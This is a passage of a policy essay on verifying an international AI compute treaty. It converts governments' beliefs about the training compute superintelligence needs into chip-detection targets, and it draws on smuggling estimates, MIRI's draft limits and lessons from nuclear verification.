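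Intelligence services could in principle learn what a leader has been told. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill the world with disinformation and noise, and may make electronic communications less secure. It concludes that human sources will become more important. Human sources suit this problem because satellites can't detect an opinion held by a handful of officials. But an estimate of a government's beliefs might then depend on one or two people, who could be mistaken or under the other side's control.

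Analysts are also tempted to fill gaps in the evidence with their own opinions. An American analyst who thinks a small project is hopeless may assume Chinese scientists have reached the same conclusion and read their silence as agreement. One partial safeguard is to have a separate team argue from the most optimistic assumptions a competent foreign scientist could defend.

A MIRI researcher describes a different way to find out what a covert project could achieve. International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they thought a violator might have. He is undecided about the idea, comparing it both to ordinary security testing and to chasing a ghost off a cliff. It would improve the planner's own estimate of what an undetected project could do, but its effect on a violator's beliefs would depend on the results. Repeated failure might discourage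 cheating, while rapid progress would show potential violators that a few thousand chips were enough.

### What American and Chinese leaders appear to believe

Analysts disagree about how much China's leaders care about highly capable AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks, is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. He cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead describes a focus on adoption. The State Council's 2025 plan aims to spread AI applications across 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years, which Carnegie Endowment calls a strategic bet on integrating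 AI throughout society.

The two accounts are compatible, since a government can put AI into every factory and also fund AGI research. The diffusion plan is better evidence of what China wants from AI over the next few years, and the institutes are better evidence that some officials take AGI seriously. Neither shows how much compute anyone in Beijing thinks AGI would take.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping asked how humans could get along with thinking machines (People's Daily, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). He also called for AI to remain under human control at all times and urged countries not to overstretch the idea of national security (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his attendance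 as a sign that Beijing wanted to make AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. A leader has less reason to cheat if he fears losing control of AI, and more if he sees it as the basis of national power. The speech supports both readings of Xi, and a leader who didn't fear losing control might say the same things to foreign delegates.

American evidence is no clearer. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire AGI (*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The recommendation shows how much the commission valued AGI, but Congress can ignore it. In September 2026 President Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of AI, and China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to the change (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's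 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). Trump may have changed the name without changing his view of what the technology will do.

One participant in the AI 2040 discussion thought both governments still saw AI as merely an important economic and military technology. If so, their present views are a poor guide to the beliefs that matter, which are those they would hold once they were alarmed enough to sign a treaty.

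The most useful clue may be Delaney's report that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. He adds that this could leave China working on new designs that need less compute. An official who thinks that language models are a dead end, and that a cleverer design would need far fewer chips, might find a small covert project attractive, even though an American analyst might hear such doubts and classify the Chinese as bearish.

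### Allowing for surprises

Estimates of a government's beliefs can go out of date suddenly. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that neither the United States and China nor their companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is rarely visible until some development exposes it. For example, the release of DeepSeek-R1 revealed a much narrower gap between the two countries than people had assumed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, already had the computing infrastructure and the talent. Outsiders could have known about these resources without predicting what DeepSeek would achieve with them.

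Planners should therefore work with a range instead of a single figure. Suppose their best estimate of the smallest project that would tempt a particular government is 10^27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of one power of ten to allow for bad intelligence and possible breakthroughs. To be 90 percent sure that inspectors could find any project that tempted it, planners would have to set the detection target at 10^25.7 FLOP. If there are two such governments and the errors in the estimates are independent, the target falls to 10^25.4 FLOP, and with ten it falls to 10^24.7.

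Better knowledge of a government's beliefs would make the inspectors' work easier. If diplomacy and intelligence halved the uncertainty about the single government's beliefs, the target could rise to 10^26.4 FLOP, which would let inspectors miss projects more than four times as large. The gain would last only until the next discovery changed those beliefs.

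## From a belief to a number of chips

Inspectors look for chips, so negotiators have to convert a belief about compute into a number of chips. A well-run training project might use 40 percent of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. One chip then performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, which gives

chips = believed requirement / (1.25 × 10^22 × years)

The MIRI draft's more generous assumptions, which give 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, would lower every chip count in the table below by about 60 percent. This difference is small compared with the disagreement over the requirement itself.

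### Chips for each belief

| Believed requirement (FLOP) | Six months | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 16 |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 160 |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| 10^28 | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 400,000 | 160,000 |

At 2025 prices, the 80 chips that would perform 10^24 FLOP in a year cost about $2.5 million and draw roughly 110 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. For 10^26 FLOP, a violator needs 8,000 chips, $250 million and 11 megawatts. For 10^28, it needs 800,000 chips, $25 billion and more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites would probably detect a gigawatt data centre but almost certainly not 80 chips.

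Inspectors need to convert the size of the smallest project that would tempt the violator, not the violator's best estimate of the requirement. For example, the government whose median estimate was 10^28 FLOP starts to cheat at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors who converted its median would look for 800,000 chips, although 24,000 would be enough to tempt it.

The figure also has to cover the whole project, because developers run many experiments before a final training run and some of their large runs fail. If a government thinks the final run would take 10^26 FLOP and expects experiments to take another 3 × 10^26, it needs 32,000 chips for a year instead of 8,000.

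A target number of chips needs a deadline, because inspectors have to guard against every combination of chips and time that would supply the compute a potential violator believes is needed. Someone who thinks 10^26 FLOP is enough could use 8,000 chips for a year or 96,000 for a month. The larger cluster is easier to find, but inspectors have only a month to find it.

A smaller project takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have a 20 percent chance each year of exposing a project of any size. In the worked example, a 65 percent chance of detection deters even a government that is certain of success. The cumulative risk reaches 65 percent after about 4.7 years, which is how long 1,700 chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP. The government would not try to hide a project with fewer chips, because the risk would pass 65 percent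 before the work was finished.

For this government, the detection target is 1,700 chips, not 8,000. Above that size, inspectors need a better than 20 percent chance of detection per year. They need a 65 percent chance of finding 8,000 chips within a year, and the same chance of finding 16,000 within six months. A less confident government, one that gave its project a 30 percent chance of success, would accept a detection risk of only 35 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would reach that risk in 1.9 years, and it would need at least 4,100 chips to finish by then.

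### How quickly the number falls

If the requirement falls threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a one-year project that needs 8,000 chips today would need about 2,700 if it started next year and 890 if it started in two years. After five years and eight months it would need 16, the largest cluster that the draft lets owners keep undeclared. Some estimates put the decline at a much faster rate, and at tenfold a year the same project would need only 16 chips after two years and eight months.

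A project also benefits if its scientists can switch to better methods partway through. With fixed methods, a violator would need 4,000 chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in two years. If it expected its methods to improve threefold each year, and the early work to keep its value, it would think 1,100 chips were enough for the same result.

Hidden chips wear out, but too slowly to offset the gains from more efficient methods. If a fifth fail each year, a violator who hid 8,000 would have 5,120 left after two years. With methods nine times as efficient, those chips could do the work of about 46,000 chips using today's methods.

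These calculations depend on how fast the violator expects its algorithms to improve in a secret laboratory, which may be much slower than in the open. In an online discussion of AI 2040, a member of the AI Futures Project imagined a world that had dismantled its chip industry while a covert project carried on with 100,000 chips. The covert project improved its algorithms 10- to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040, or only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year. At those rates, the 8,000-chip project would still need between 3,200 and 5,000 chips after two years.

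*Introducing Plan A* treats the falling requirement as a limit on how long a deal can last. Once researchers could train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, a deal between governments that distrust each other would become impossible, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. The essay predicts that this will take decades. A government that expected the requirement to fall threefold every year would disagree, since even the 800,000-chip project would then need only 16 chips after less than ten years.

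### How many chips could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project sets its deal between the United States and China in 2029. Its planners expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and customer records can be used to trace others. In one branch of the scenario, China hides 500,000 H100-equivalents. That would match the remaining 1.5 percent if China had about 33 million H100-equivalents by then, a sixth of the 200 million expected worldwide.

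Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure in their summary of the plan, putting about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that owners could declare. The remaining 1 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 2 million. Those chips would belong to many owners in many countries. Most of these owners would have nothing to hide, but inspectors would have to check them to find the few who did.

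Smuggling provides the best evidence about real hidden chips. Epoch AI combined two methods to get its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts the total for false allegations and for cases nobody had noticed. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by an estimate of what each one sold, which gives a median of about 700,000.

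The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch estimates 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If treaty inspectors discovered no more than the median share, they would not deter the bullish government in the worked example, which complies only if the chance of detection is at least 35 percent.

More recent reports suggest that the total may be towards the upper end of Epoch's range. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays an account of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips reaching China through companies that worked with a single intermediary. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* cites analysts who put the total as high as 1.5 million chips, drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. That many chips could exceed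 Epoch's upper bound, because newer chips count for more than one H100 each. For example, Epoch converts about 80,000 chips in one alleged scheme into 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Grunewald also describes an audit that tested how well a supplier can trace its own products. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of them, or 37 percent. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified substantially all of them, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The second search is encouraging for treaty planners, but a target of 98.5 percent leaves little room for error, and the first search missed 37 percent. A state could also do far more than a company to obstruct the search.

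Smuggled chips may still be visible to the Chinese government. Epoch notes that selling them is legal inside China, and reporters found dealers advertising them. If China complied with a treaty, its officials could probably add many of them to the register. If it meant to cheat, it would have good reason to use smuggled chips, since foreign inspectors would have the fewest records of them.

### Which beliefs inspectors could deter

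The table shows how long hidden stocks of chips of different sizes would take to perform a given amount of computation. The smallest stock is 1.5 percent of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's estimates imply for China in 2025.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^28 | Time to 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (1.5% of China's 2025 stock) | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3 months | 27 years | 270 years |
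| 290,000 (low smuggling estimate) | 3.6 × 10^27 | 10 days | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 500,000 (AI 2040) | 6.3 × 10^27 | 6 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 660,000 (median smuggling estimate) | 8.3 × 10^27 | 4 days | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| 1.6 million (high smuggling estimate) | 2 × 10^28 | 2 days | 6 months | 5 years |

Suppose inspectors left 500,000 chips unlocated and had a 20 percent chance each year of detecting a project that used them. A government that thought 10^26 FLOP was enough would expect to finish in six days and could make about 60 attempts in a year, so inspectors would not deter it. A government that thought it needed 10^28 FLOP would expect to work for 19 months, with a 30 percent risk of detection. With the payoffs in the worked example, it would cheat if it gave the project at least a 24 percent chance of success. A government that thought it needed 10^29 FLOP would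 expect to work for 16 years, with a 97 percent risk of detection, and would comply.

A government that is certain its methods would work would be deterred only if it believed it needed more computation than 500,000 chips can perform in 4.7 years, about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. That is close to the highest published estimate of the requirement, so the regime would deter only the most sceptical governments. If a government expected its methods to improve threefold a year, the threshold, measured as the computation needed with today's methods, would rise to about 10^30 FLOP, which is higher than any published estimate.

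The AI 2040 planners expect a covert project with the same chips to take more than a decade, because it would also need years of research. The regime would work if China agreed with them, but would fail if China thought a single large training run with existing methods would be enough.

Better detection would deter more governments without reducing the hidden stock. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought that if countries were serious enough to have destroyed their own chipmaking machines, spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project, and other countries would then bomb the site. That chance of detection would deter even a government certain of success if the prize were 100, but a prize of 1,000 would require a 95 percent chance.

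Inspectors could also try to locate so many of a country's chips that too few are left for the project. The share they would have to locate depends on how many chips the country has as well as on the belief.

| Belief to deter (FLOP within a year) | Share to locate if the country has 2 million chips | Share to locate if it has 33 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 99.996% | 99.9998% |
| 10^26 | 99.6% | 99.98% |
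| 10^28 | 60% | 97.6% |

Locating 98.5 percent of 33 million chips would rule out a 10^28 FLOP project within a year, but not within two. For the lower beliefs, no plausible accounting would be good enough, and inspectors would have to rely on finding the project itself.

### The 16-chip floor and the memory limit

By the MIRI draft's calculation, the 16 H100s that owners are allowed to keep undeclared would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. That figure corresponds to full utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would need five years.

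Five years is slightly longer than the 4.7 years that a government certain of success would tolerate if the annual risk of discovery were 20 percent. The floor is therefore about right for deterring someone who thinks 10^24 FLOP is enough, although MIRI did not derive it from a violator's beliefs. But the real risk of discovery might be lower, because owning 16 chips is legal under the draft, and inspectors who found them would have to prove what the chips had been computing.

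The floor is too high for more optimistic beliefs. At 40 percent utilisation, the same 16 chips would perform 10^23 FLOP in six months, which is roughly the lowest published estimate of the requirement.

In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit to its definition of a cluster. The original definition already prohibited training spread across many small undeclared sites, but MIRI concluded that inspectors would have trouble enforcing the ban. Owners would now also have to declare any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have that much in total. Owners could keep fewer undeclared chips if the chips had more memory relative to their speed. The H200, for example, is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so an owner could keep nine undeclared instead of 16.

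MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on undeclared hardware and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. These results come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it highly unlikely that the violator could keep the project secret.

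The number of sites probably matters more than the cost. In the worked example, doubling the cost of a project from 2 to 4 raises the minimum chance of success that makes cheating worthwhile by only 2.5 percentage points, from 15 to 17.5 percent. The effect of adding sites depends on how many there already are. Suppose each site independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being discovered in a year, and that discovering one exposes the project.

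| Size of project | Sites at 16 chips each | Chance of discovery | With five times as many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 chips | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 8,000 chips | 500 | 39% | 92% |

The memory limit could therefore deter a violator that believes it needs 10^26 FLOP while making almost no difference to one that believes it needs 10^24. MIRI calculated the fivefold increase for frontier-scale training, so it might not apply to a project as small as 10^24 FLOP.

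### Significant quantities

Nuclear inspectors have worked to a fixed target since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

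The IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb components.

A compute treaty could define a significant quantity as, say, 10^26 FLOP. It could not copy the fixed deadlines, because how quickly a violator reaches that total depends on how many chips it has. For example, inspectors would have a year to find 8,000 chips but only a month to find 96,000.

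The nuclear standard does not account for what a particular government believes. It does not need to, because scientists in any country can measure the same critical masses, and a government that thought it could build a bomb with 10 grams of plutonium would soon discover its mistake. Experts still dispute the IAEA's figures, however. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kilograms would be enough for a weapon. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the IAEA's figures to about an eighth. Defenders reply that the figures are for the first bomb built by a state with no experience.

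So even with settled physics, the answer depends on how skilled a violator the planner has in mind. The beliefs in the conversion table span a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of eight in the disagreement over plutonium, and no government can measure which belief is correct.

The IAEA also sometimes has difficulty meeting its own target. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors have to supplement the accounts with cameras, seals and visits. The target is still useful because inspectors can see where their methods are inadequate, and everybody knows what standard they are trying to meet.

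Publishing a figure for compute would be riskier. If an international body announced that 1,000 chips were a significant quantity, some governments might read this as an official estimate that 1,000 chips were enough. Inspectors could call the figure a precaution, but a leader hoping to justify a covert project could reject that description.

Governments might also simply bargain over the number. Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963 could be summed up by the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven, having earlier asked for about twenty, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty instead.

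### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from what a treaty permits to what it forbids. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a target for it: Iran should need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. They achieved this by cutting the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060 and the stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. They could have accepted a larger stock with fewer centrifuges, because only the combined effect on breakout time mattered.

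The standard still depends on a significant quantity, since somebody has to decide how much uranium a bomb needs. It also covers only what Iran could do at known sites with known machines, and excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. Inspectors had to guard against secret sites separately, by monitoring uranium mines and centrifuge production. *Introducing Plan A* cites the deal as an example of how fragile such agreements are, because it lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew in 2018. In July 2024 the American secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

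A proposal posted online in September 2026, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, applies the idea to AI. It would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach a dangerous capability, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. An estimate of three years is meant to guarantee at least one year in practice, so that slow institutions have time to react.

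The large margin is necessary because AI speeds up its own development. Having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a state enrich the other half, but a model most of the way to a dangerous capability can help researchers reach it. According to the proposal, the last fifth of the distance should take less time than the fifth before it. The proposal would therefore let the treaty's overseers tighten the limits when better methods leaked, and even order companies to destroy models that had been legal.

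Breakout time has an advantage over a fixed number of FLOP because it accounts for what a violator starts with, including released models and automated researchers. Inspectors can also use it to work out the annual chance of detection they need. In the worked example, to deter a government that is certain of success, they need a 65 percent chance of finding the project before it finishes. That requires an annual chance of 65 percent if the breakout time is one year, 41 percent if it is two years, and 30 percent if it is three.

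The author thinks that, at the current pace, AI will be able to improve itself in one to two years, which is less than the breakout time the proposal demands. Destroying the most advanced models would set a violator back by at most six to eight months, because the best downloadable models are only that far behind. The treaty would have to gain the remaining time by limiting chips.

The number of chips again depends on belief. Suppose a laboratory with 660,000 H100-equivalents (roughly what Epoch AI says the American company xAI had at the end of 2025) would take 18 months to reach the forbidden capability. To extend this to three years, the treaty must leave a violator with so few chips that it progresses half as fast.

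| Expected effect of a tenfold cut in compute | Hidden chips consistent with a three-year breakout time |
|---|---|
| Progress is 6 times slower (AI 2040's estimate) | 270,000 |
| Progress is 2 times slower | 66,000 |
| Progress is 1.5 times slower | 13,000 |

A planner who accepted AI 2040's estimate could tolerate 270,000 hidden chips. A government that thought a tenfold cut would slow it only 1.5-fold would expect to finish in 21 months with the same chips. To deter it, inspectors would need a 45 percent chance of finding the project each year, instead of the 30 percent the planner thought sufficient.

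## When planning for the most bullish actor costs too much

Some people believe a single computer would be enough to build superintelligence. Taken literally, a rule based on the most optimistic potential violator would require inspectors to find every such computer in the world. Steven Byrnes's estimate that one gaming card could run a human-level system comes close to this view. Planners could always find somebody more optimistic.

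If a covert project needs scarce resources, planners can rule out most extreme believers because they couldn't run one. Planners can rule out fewer people as the resources believed necessary shrink. If the belief is that one powerful computer is enough, they can rule out almost nobody, because millions of people can afford one, hide it in a spare room and work without accomplices.

The most worried party's fears have no lower limit either. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, published a paper arguing that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. On this account, American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. The paper compares this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A government with this view would probably find no detection target low enough.

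### What a very low floor costs

Money is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial monitoring hardware for AI 2040's Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The cost is this low because about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres. If the other 1 percent came to 2 million chips in groups of 16, inspectors would have 125,000 sites to visit. At an assumed $50,000 a visit, one round would cost about $6 billion. If each of those chips were at a separate site, a round would cost $100 billion. Neither estimate includes inspecting gaming computers.

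Intrusion is harder to accept. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures one side also shows it weaknesses in the other that it could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and built for one purpose, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley puts large AI clusters in between, since they are easy to see but may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at the same time.

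Small clusters are more like the fermenter, because a hundred chips draw about 140 kilowatts whether they belong to a hospital, a bank or a weapons laboratory. Inspectors would have to go inside to find out what the chips were computing, and they might learn far more than whether the owner was complying. If the threshold were one chip, they might also want to examine drones and missiles. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive domains such as weapons. Searching private homes would also meet resistance, especially in democracies.

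Much useful research would also come under inspection. If about two-thirds of recent AI innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s, as research cited by MIRI suggests, a threshold well below 16 would cover the laboratories that produced many of them. Some of that work is dangerous because it lowers the compute requirement. But the same laboratories also use small clusters for medicine, climate models and AI safety, and the clusters' owners would all have to register, wait for approvals and explain their work to foreign officials.

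Looking for smaller clusters also produces more false alarms. Suppose satellite images and electricity records flag 90 percent of the buildings that hide a cluster and 1 percent of those that don't. A country might have 1,000 buildings that could house 10,000 chips and 100,000 that could house 100 chips. Inspectors would get about ten false alarms when looking for the larger cluster and about 1,000 when looking for the smaller one. At the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, checking all 1,000 would take 50 years, and the accusing country could not dismiss its suspicions about the buildings still unchecked.

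These costs can prevent a treaty altogether. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The treaty's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Better data analysis may not break the loop, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's ability to mobilise its chips. Daley expects some technical demands to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". A standard based on the most extreme believer would let opponents make such demands indefinitely.

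### A stopping rule

Planners should stop lowering the detection target when the next reduction would create more danger than it removes. On both sides of the comparison, the danger is that somebody builds superintelligence. Lowering the target from one level to another is worthwhile if

b × k × g × D > m × R

Here b is the chance that some actor will think a project between the two levels is worth running, and k is the chance that this actor could run it in secret. The tighter inspections have an extra chance, g, of deterring or stopping the project, which would otherwise create a danger D. The chance that the tighter inspections would make the treaty fail, because a major country refused to sign or walked out, is m, and R is the danger that the treaty prevents.

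A covert project is dangerous in two ways. It might succeed, with probability s, or it might fail but still break the treaty when somebody discovers it, with probability f. So

D = s + (1 − s) × f × R

Suppose, with illustrative numbers throughout, that the detection target is 1,000 H100-equivalents and a delegation wants to lower it to 100 because a medium-sized state might be tempted by a brain-like design. The delegation puts the chance of some government being tempted at 10 percent over the life of the treaty. A hundred chips cost only about $3 million, but the researchers would be hard to find, so the government has a 50 percent chance of starting the project in secret. Tighter inspections would add 30 percentage points to the chance of stopping it. That may be generous, since MIRI's drafters are unsure that inspectors could find even sites of 1,000.

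The project has a 2 percent chance of success. A defender of Plan A in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* considers leaps to designs that need far less compute rare, which supports a low figure. If the project fails, it has a 30 percent chance of breaking the treaty. The treaty itself reduces the chance of superintelligence by 20 percentage points. D is then about 8 percent, and lowering the target removes

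0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.0012

or 0.12 percentage points of danger. Dividing by R gives a limit for m of about 0.6 percent. The delegation should get its way only if the new inspections have less than a 0.6 percent chance of costing the world the treaty. Inspectors would need a right to enter thousands of banks, universities and military offices, and the risk of a major country refusing seems much higher than that. The target should stay at 1,000.

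The answer is sensitive to s. If the planners gave the small project a 20 percent chance of success, they could accept a risk to the treaty of up to about 1.9 percent. Such intrusive inspections still seem likely to pose a greater risk than that, but the case would be closer. Counting money, privacy and lost research as well would strengthen the argument for stopping.

The same rule covers the single computer. Somebody is certain to believe it could work and be able to try, so b and k are both 1. But even house-to-house searches might stop only 5 percent of attempts, and a planner might give all the attempts together a one-in-a-million chance of success. No government would leave a treaty because a hobbyist had failed, so f is zero. The searches would be worthwhile only if they had less than a one-in-four-million chance of ending the treaty. A hobbyist's mistaken belief is mostly harmless,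 so it deserves less attention than a state's, which could wreck the treaty if the state acted on it.

If S is the lowest target that passes this test, measured in FLOP like the other quantities, the rule for the detection target becomes

T = max(S, min(V, C, W))

When S is larger, inspectors leave a gap. Either some actor is still tempted by a project that inspectors will probably miss, some party still fears such a project, or the planner has to accept a risk it would rather avoid. The treaty then needs other ways to deal with the gap.

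Anyone can get the answer they want from this rule by choosing convenient numbers, but they would have to say which number they were changing. For example, a delegation that wanted to search every building would have to argue that small projects are likely to work or that nobody would mind the searches.

### The nuclear specialists' warning

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, nuclear specialists Panda and James McKeon (2026) advise AI researchers that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that this gets harder as the stakes rise; fear of a Soviet first strike, for instance, never really left American planning. But they think the primary obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad, and they expect AI verification to face the same difficulty.

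In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Disagreements about inspection procedures and treaty language were also obstacles. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities for spying. According to Daley, each government based its figure on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and neither figure came from a technical expert.

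Neither the three annual inspections the Soviets offered nor the seven the Americans proposed would have made cheating impossible. Suppose seismologists recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose at random which to investigate. A single secret test would have had a 6 percent chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and 14 percent under the American one. If ten of the tremors had been secret tests, the chance of investigating at least one would have been 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven. Seven would have been better, but even three would have been a serious risk for a country that needed a series of tests to develop a weapon.

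Opponents of a ban also argued that a country could evade it by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would muffle the explosion. The effect was real, but estimates of its usefulness depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents assumed that evasion would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. In negotiations over compute, opponents could make the same argument about a brain-like AI design that needs very few chips, since nobody can rule it out or say how likely it is.

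Because one country demanded certainty about compliance and the other about secrecy, the treaty they settled for put no limit on underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

The reply is that a missed violation may be irreversible with superintelligence. One secret nuclear test in 1963 would not have decided the Cold War, and the other side could have resumed its own tests. A covert AI project might need to succeed only once. It would also leave little time to respond, because a regime "provides information, not a warning", as Daley puts it, if it discovers a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model.

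*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) recommends planning for a crisis caused by technology because national security leaders rarely get to choose what they deal with. George W. Bush, for example, planned to reduce America's commitments abroad but reversed course after the September 11 attacks. But a government can prepare for a bad outcome without requiring inspectors to rule it out. It can rehearse what it would do if somebody found a 100-chip project without searching every building that could house one.

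Irreversibility is also a reason to avoid a treaty so intrusive that it fails. Without a treaty, several companies and governments may race openly towards the same irreversible result. The stopping rule accounts for this by measuring both sides of the comparison as the chance of superintelligence. If superintelligence would be ten times as harmful, both sides grow tenfold and the answer stays the same. The reply is strongest when planners think a small hidden project is about as likely to succeed as an open race, but few planners think this.

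Experience with nuclear verification is also a poor guide to finding very small targets, because nuclear inspectors have never had to look for something as common as a computer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record and politics of verification in three types of nuclear agreement, then applies the lessons mainly to AI development that relies on thousands of chips.

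Daley suggests settling some technical disputes before governments commit to a position. Independent teams would try to evade a proposed system under conditions agreed in advance, disclose who paid them and report how uncertain their results were. A jointly trusted panel would handle tests that might teach violators how to cheat. These tests would give planners better figures for g in the stopping rule, though not for s. The process might also take too long. The international group of scientists that developed the methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty worked for two decades.

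### Heavier penalties

Raising the penalty is the most obvious way to deter an actor when inspectors will probably miss its project. In the earlier worked example, a bullish government gives its project a 30 percent chance of success, the prize is worth 100 and the project costs 2. The penalty needed to deter that government rises steeply as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter the bullish government |
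|---|---|
| 20% | 110 |
| 10% | 250 |
| 5% | 530 |
| 1% | 2,770 |

The penalty a government can fear is limited by what it has to lose. If its rulers value their survival and all their other interests at 300, the largest penalty they can fear is 300, and inspectors need at least an 8.5 percent chance of finding the project to deter them. Penalties can therefore make up for mediocre detection, but not for a complete lack of it.

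Severe penalties also make mistakes more harmful. Other countries might hesitate to treat some unexplained electricity use as grounds for sanctions that could ruin a nuclear power. A potential violator that expected them to hesitate would take the threat less seriously.

The website of If Anyone Builds It argues that a coalition could overcome this hesitation. If the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and other major powers thought their lives depended on stopping superintelligence and made clear that they would use force, even a leader who disagreed would probably not defy them. The website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for attacking a weapons programme. That precedent is weaker for a small covert AI project, because the United States knew where Iran's main nuclear sites were.

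### Threatened sabotage

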